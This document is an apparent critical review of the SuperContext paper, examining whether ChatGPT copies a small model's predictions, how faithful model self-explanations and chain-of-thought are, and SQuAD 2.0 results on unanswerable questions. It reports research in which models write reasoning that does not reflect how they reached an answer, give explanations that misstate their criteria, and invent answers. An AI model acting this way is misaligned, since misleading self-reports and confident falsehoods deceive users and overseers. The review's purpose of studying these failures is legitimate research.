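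A 2025 conference paper that Yang co-wrote, *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), found stronger copying in ChatGPT itself. The team gave gpt-3.5-turbo long additions with flawless working, and it answered 76.8% correctly. When they added a sentence to the instruction suggesting a wrong answer and left the working unchanged, accuracy fell to 19.8%. The same kind of hint had no effect on school word problems, where accuracy stayed at 100%, so how far ChatGPT follows a hint evidently depends a lot on the task. Including two solved examples in the prompt also roughly halved the average effect of tampering with the instruction, which may be part of why solved examples helped SuperICL. However, these hints were a user's unsupported opinion, whereas ELECTRA's predictions come with a confidence score and are usually right.

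Another option is to leave out the small model's answer, so that the large model has nothing to copy. *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM? (2026)* tries this with Claude Sonnet 5 on credit defaults. Some of its prompts contain only the client details that a trained classifier relies on most, and others use solved examples that the classifier was unsure about. These prompts pass on part of what the classifier learned without giving its prediction for the client. SuperContext would perform much worse with this change, given how much SuperICL lost without the prediction for the test case.

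### Asking the model what influenced it

Yang and colleagues also used the interpreter prompt to ask the models which solved examples had influenced them. ChatGPT tended to name those near the start of the prompt, and InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, named the first and last. The researchers connect this with "lost in the middle", the tendency of language models to make poor use of material in the middle of a long prompt.

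The counts show which examples the models named, but those examples may not have changed the answer. Measuring influence would require removing or moving an example and checking whether the answer changes. A model asked to pick items from a list may favour the first few regardless of their effect, and that alone would produce ChatGPT's pattern. Yang and colleagues advise caution about the explanations. The interpreter's ratings of the small model's influence would be the most direct evidence of whether ChatGPT copies, but the paper doesn't report them.

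Asking for an explanation also lowered ChatGPT's average from 80.05 to 78.77, about a point below ELECTRA alone. The request must have changed some of the answers, so the explanations describe a somewhat different process from the one that produced the higher score. *From Plausible to Actionable (2026)* raises this as a general problem with self-explanations, and adds that a model can give different answers and explanations when run twice on the same prompt.

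Even reasoning that a model writes out *before* its answer may have little to do with the answer. Bao and colleagues tested this by corrupting the written steps and, separately, by changing the instruction while keeping the steps fixed. Ideally the answer would depend only on the steps, which happened in four of 24 combinations of model and task. In five, the answer depended on the instruction and not on the steps, as if the model had reached its answer first and written the steps to fit. When the steps for an addition were faulty, gpt-3.5-turbo still gave the correct sum more than 60% of the time. GPT-4 was more accurate than gpt-3.5-turbo, but its answers depended only on the steps no more often.

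Newer models give more reason for optimism. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. A second model had to predict how the first would answer a slightly different case, with and without the first model's explanation. The explanations removed 11% to 37% of the prediction errors, and they helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones. This suggests that the models have some access to their own criteria. But 5% to 15% of the explanations misled every predicting model. GPT-5.2, for example, said it would let a car kill four men because it preferred not to intervene, but it intervened when the four people in the car's path were women.

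The evidence is mixed on whether larger models explain their own predictions better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit a text to reverse their own prediction, and found that success rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations improved with size in the Qwen 3 family, but saw no clear trend among the leading companies' models.

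Ratings on a numerical scale deserve less trust than explanations in words. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness (2026)* found that models' stated confidence tracks whether they will stick with an answer more closely than whether the answer is right. On one test, Gemma 4 31B reported a confidence of 100 in 98.6% of its valid replies. Influence ratings could easily have the same fault. ChatGPT might report a high influence whenever it agreed with ELECTRA, even when it would have chosen that label anyway. One could check the ratings by reversing ELECTRA's label in the prompt and seeing whether the answers with high influence ratings were the ones that changed.

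## Unanswerable questions: fewer invented answers, more refusals

Yang and colleagues also claim that SuperContext reduces hallucinations. They tested this on reading comprehension questions, about half of which can't be answered from the passage. With a small model's answer in its prompt, ChatGPT invented fewer answers to the unanswerable questions, but it also got far fewer of the answerable ones right. Its overall score rose by less than two points and stayed well below what a small model can score alone.

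### What SQuAD 2.0 measures

The questions come from SQuAD 2.0, a dataset that Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) introduced in *Know What You Don't Know*. For each question, a system must either copy the answer from a paragraph or abstain. Yang and colleagues used the development set of 11,873 questions, of which 5,945 have no answer in the paragraph. Crowdworkers wrote the unanswerable questions to look answerable and made sure each paragraph contained a tempting wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question is what the treaty was called. Its name isn't in the paragraph, but a careless reader might answer "Bald Eagle Protection Act".

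The main score is exact match, which means the system's answer to an answerable question has to be identical to a reference answer. If the question is unanswerable, only abstaining counts as correct, so a system that always abstains scores 50.07. A few of the labels are wrong. Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 100 of the "unanswerable" questions and found that the paragraph did answer about seven of them.

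Yang and colleagues chose SQuAD 2.0 because both kinds of model can attempt it. RoBERTa-large can mark the answer in the paragraph, and ChatGPT can write it out. But the dataset covers only part of what people mean by hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) separate answers that contradict the prompt from answers that contradict the training data or the outside world. SQuAD 2.0 tests whether the passage supports an answer, which is closer to the first kind. For example, one paragraph identifies *Y. pestis* as the cause of the Black Death, and the question asks who discovered *Y. pestis*. "Alexandre Yersin" is correct but counts as an error because his name isn't in the paragraph.

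The test does not cover false claims made from memory. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, and it gave three different wrong dates. According to Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases with AI-fabricated citations by June 2026. A small model that only picks words out of a supplied passage would not help with either problem.

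### ChatGPT's results

The prompt tells the large model to extract the shortest answer from the passage, or to reply with a question mark if the answer isn't there. It then gives RoBERTa-large's output as "a potential answer". Unlike the classification prompts, the printed template includes no confidence score and doesn't mention that the suggestion comes from a fine-tuned model.

| | ChatGPT alone | With 16 examples | With selected examples | SuperContext, zero-shot |
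|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions right | 32.35 | 13.22 | 24.22 | 54.65 |
| Answerable questions right | 79.35 | 76.25 | 74.48 | 60.71 |
| Exact match, all questions | 55.82 | 44.69 | 49.31 | 57.68 |
| Replies in valid format | 96.97 | 99.49 | 94.47 | 85.18 |

Because the two kinds of question are almost equally common, exact match is very nearly the average of the first two rows:

$$\frac{54.65 + 60.71}{2} = 57.68, \qquad \frac{32.35 + 79.35}{2} = 55.85.$$

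SuperContext got about 1,326 more of the unanswerable questions right and about 1,105 fewer of the answerable ones. The net gain is about 221 questions out of 11,873, or 1.86 points.

The paper doesn't report what happened to the lost 1,105. ChatGPT may have abstained, given a wrong answer or written something the scoring program couldn't read. The design of *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) would help here. That study asks eight Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT models each multiple-choice question twice, once with the right answer among the options and once without it, and counts needless abstentions separately from false answers.

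In Yang and colleagues' table, the two versions with solved examples beat SuperContext by 14 to 16 points on answerable questions and produce more replies in valid format. This contradicts their claim that SuperContext is better "in terms of all metrics". They also highlight SuperContext's score of 54.65 on unanswerable questions, against 13.22 for ChatGPT with 16 examples. ChatGPT alone, at 32.35, is a fairer baseline, because adding the examples made it much worse at abstaining.

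### Replies in the wrong format

The prompt asks for the answer in JSON, a structured text format that other programs can read. With SuperContext, about one reply in seven wasn't valid JSON, compared with one in 33 for ChatGPT alone. The paper also gives exact match among the valid replies only, which makes it possible to calculate how many points they contributed:

$$\text{SuperContext: } 0.8518 \times 57.81 = 49.2, \qquad \text{ChatGPT alone: } 0.9697 \times 54.76 = 53.1.$$

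The other 8.4 points of SuperContext's score came from malformed replies that the scoring still counted as correct. Some of these may be plain-English refusals that a human reader would accept. But if only valid JSON counts, as it would for a program that needs it, SuperContext lowered ChatGPT's score by almost four points.

Malformed replies affect Llama 2's results even more. With SuperContext and 16 examples, it scored 63.65 on unanswerable questions, 32.12 on answerable ones and 47.91 overall, which is lower than it would have scored by always abstaining. Only 41.73% of its replies were valid, and these contributed 18.1 points of the overall score. About half of the malformed replies must therefore have counted as correct, which matches the share of questions that are unanswerable. The scoring most likely treated malformed replies as abstentions, which would mean that most of Llama 2's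 apparent abstentions were failures to produce valid JSON.

This would also explain an inconsistency in the row for plain Llama 2. Its scores of 3.72 on unanswerable questions and 31.87 on answerable ones average to about 18, but the paper reports an exact match of 46.48. If that figure is right, the score on unanswerable questions would have to be about 61, and SuperContext's improvement there would be less than three points instead of 60.

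Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 on the task. The better version scored 47.22, with 97.17% of its replies in valid format and no credit for malformed ones. SuperContext's 0.69-point lead over this version therefore depends entirely on the credit it received for its own malformed replies.

### RoBERTa-large alone

The paper reports the small model's score alone on GLUE-X, but not on SQuAD 2.0. This is a serious omission, because RoBERTa-large is very good at SQuAD 2.0. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, reported an exact match of 86.5 (the human score is 86.3) on the same development set, almost 29 points above SuperContext with ChatGPT.

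The set-ups differ. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned their own copy of RoBERTa-large, which may have been weaker. The 2019 model also had an advantage under exact match, because it selects words from the passage and so can't break the format or rephrase the answer. ChatGPT could lose a point just by writing "in 1937" where the reference answer is "1937". A classifier trained alongside the 2019 model decides whether the question is answerable.

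Wording can't explain the whole gap, though. The published model's overall error rate was 13.5%, so it must have got at least 73% of the unanswerable questions right, even if all its mistakes were on those. By the same reasoning, it got at least 73% of the answerable ones right. SuperContext got 54.65% of the unanswerable questions and 60.71% of the answerable ones right.

If Yang and colleagues' RoBERTa was anywhere near as good as the published one, ChatGPT must have rejected thousands of correct suggestions. That would be a sharp change from the classification tasks, where it mostly copied the small model. The prompt might be responsible, since it gives ChatGPT no reason to trust the "potential answer". Alternatively, their RoBERTa may have been much worse. Including its own score in the table would have settled the question.

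This was also the easiest setting for the small model. Its training and test questions come from the same dataset, so the experiment doesn't test performance on unfamiliar data.

### When the trade is worth making

Yang and colleagues' best defence is that the two kinds of error aren't equally harmful. They point out that users have trouble noticing false statements, whereas anyone can see that a system has declined to answer. Where false answers do real damage, it could make sense to give up 1,105 right answers to avoid 1,326 invented ones.

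Suppose a company uses one of these systems to answer customers' questions from its policy documents, and half of the questions have no answer there. A right answer saves $10 of staff time, an abstention saves nothing, and a false answer costs money to correct. The table shows the net value per 100 questions. For ChatGPT and SuperContext, every missed answerable question is counted as an abstention, which is the best case for them. For the published RoBERTa, every mistake is counted as a false answer, which is the worst case.

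| Cost of a false answer | ChatGPT alone | SuperContext with ChatGPT | RoBERTa-large alone, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $227 | $190 | $297 |
| $12 | −$10 | $31 | $202 |
| $30 | −$620 | −$378 | −$41 |

At $12 per false answer, SuperContext turns a small loss into a small profit, so the paper's argument can work, but only in a narrow range. Below about $8, ChatGPT alone does better than SuperContext, and above about $13, the company would do better to send every question to its staff. If the lost right answers became false answers instead of abstentions, SuperContext wouldn't overtake ChatGPT until a false answer cost about $50, and by then both would be losing a lot of money. The published RoBERTa beats SuperContext whatever a false answer costs.

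A classifier for answerability has another advantage, which is that the company can adjust it. The systems that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested abstain when the estimated probability that a question is unanswerable passes a threshold, and a cautious user can lower that threshold. Kalai and colleagues propose something similar for large models: put the penalty in the prompt. They would tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong one. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right then gains by answering only if

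$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0,$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. For the company with a $12 cost, the penalty is 1.2 times the reward, so $t$ is about 0.55.

### Abstention in newer models

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess partly because tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores an equally knowledgeable one that abstains when unsure. They published a version of the argument in *Nature* in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. SQuAD 2.0 rewards guessing less than most benchmarks do, since abstaining earns full credit on half of its questions.

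The broadest test of abstention is *AbstentionBench*, in which Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) ran 20 models on 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0. GPT-4o abstained on 69% of the questions where it should have, averaged over the datasets. Model size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 abstained on 66% of these questions with 8 billion parameters and 68% with 405 billion.

Training models to reason at length made them worse at handling unanswerable questions. Two reasoning models abstained 24 percentage points less often, on average, than the ordinary models they were built from. Given only "How many bolts in total does it take?", one of them treated it as a question about the Golden Gate Bridge and answered 1,000,000. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that such models have internal signs of whether a problem is solvable, but their answers often don't reflect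 them.

Kirichenko and colleagues also wrote a general instruction describing when to abstain, which made the models abstain more often without making them much more likely to refuse answerable questions. SuperContext's prompt already contains an instruction to abstain, so ChatGPT in 2023 may have needed more than that. But with newer models, it makes sense to try a better instruction before adding a second model.

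Since then, researchers have mostly tried to train the behaviour into the model. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gives a model a reward for "I don't know" during training. Changing the size of the reward shifts the balance between accuracy and false answers. A moderate reward cut false answers with little loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) instead rewards models for reasoning efficiently, to address the problem that AbstentionBench found.

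The most recent figures are for questions answered from memory. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures how often a model that doesn't know the answer gives a wrong one instead of admitting ignorance. In June 2026, arrowtsx.dev's blog post *Bigger models are not the way* listed the company's rates as 28% for GLM-5.2, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 86% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. By November, on an updated version of the test, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 4.2%, which Voss reports was the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly.
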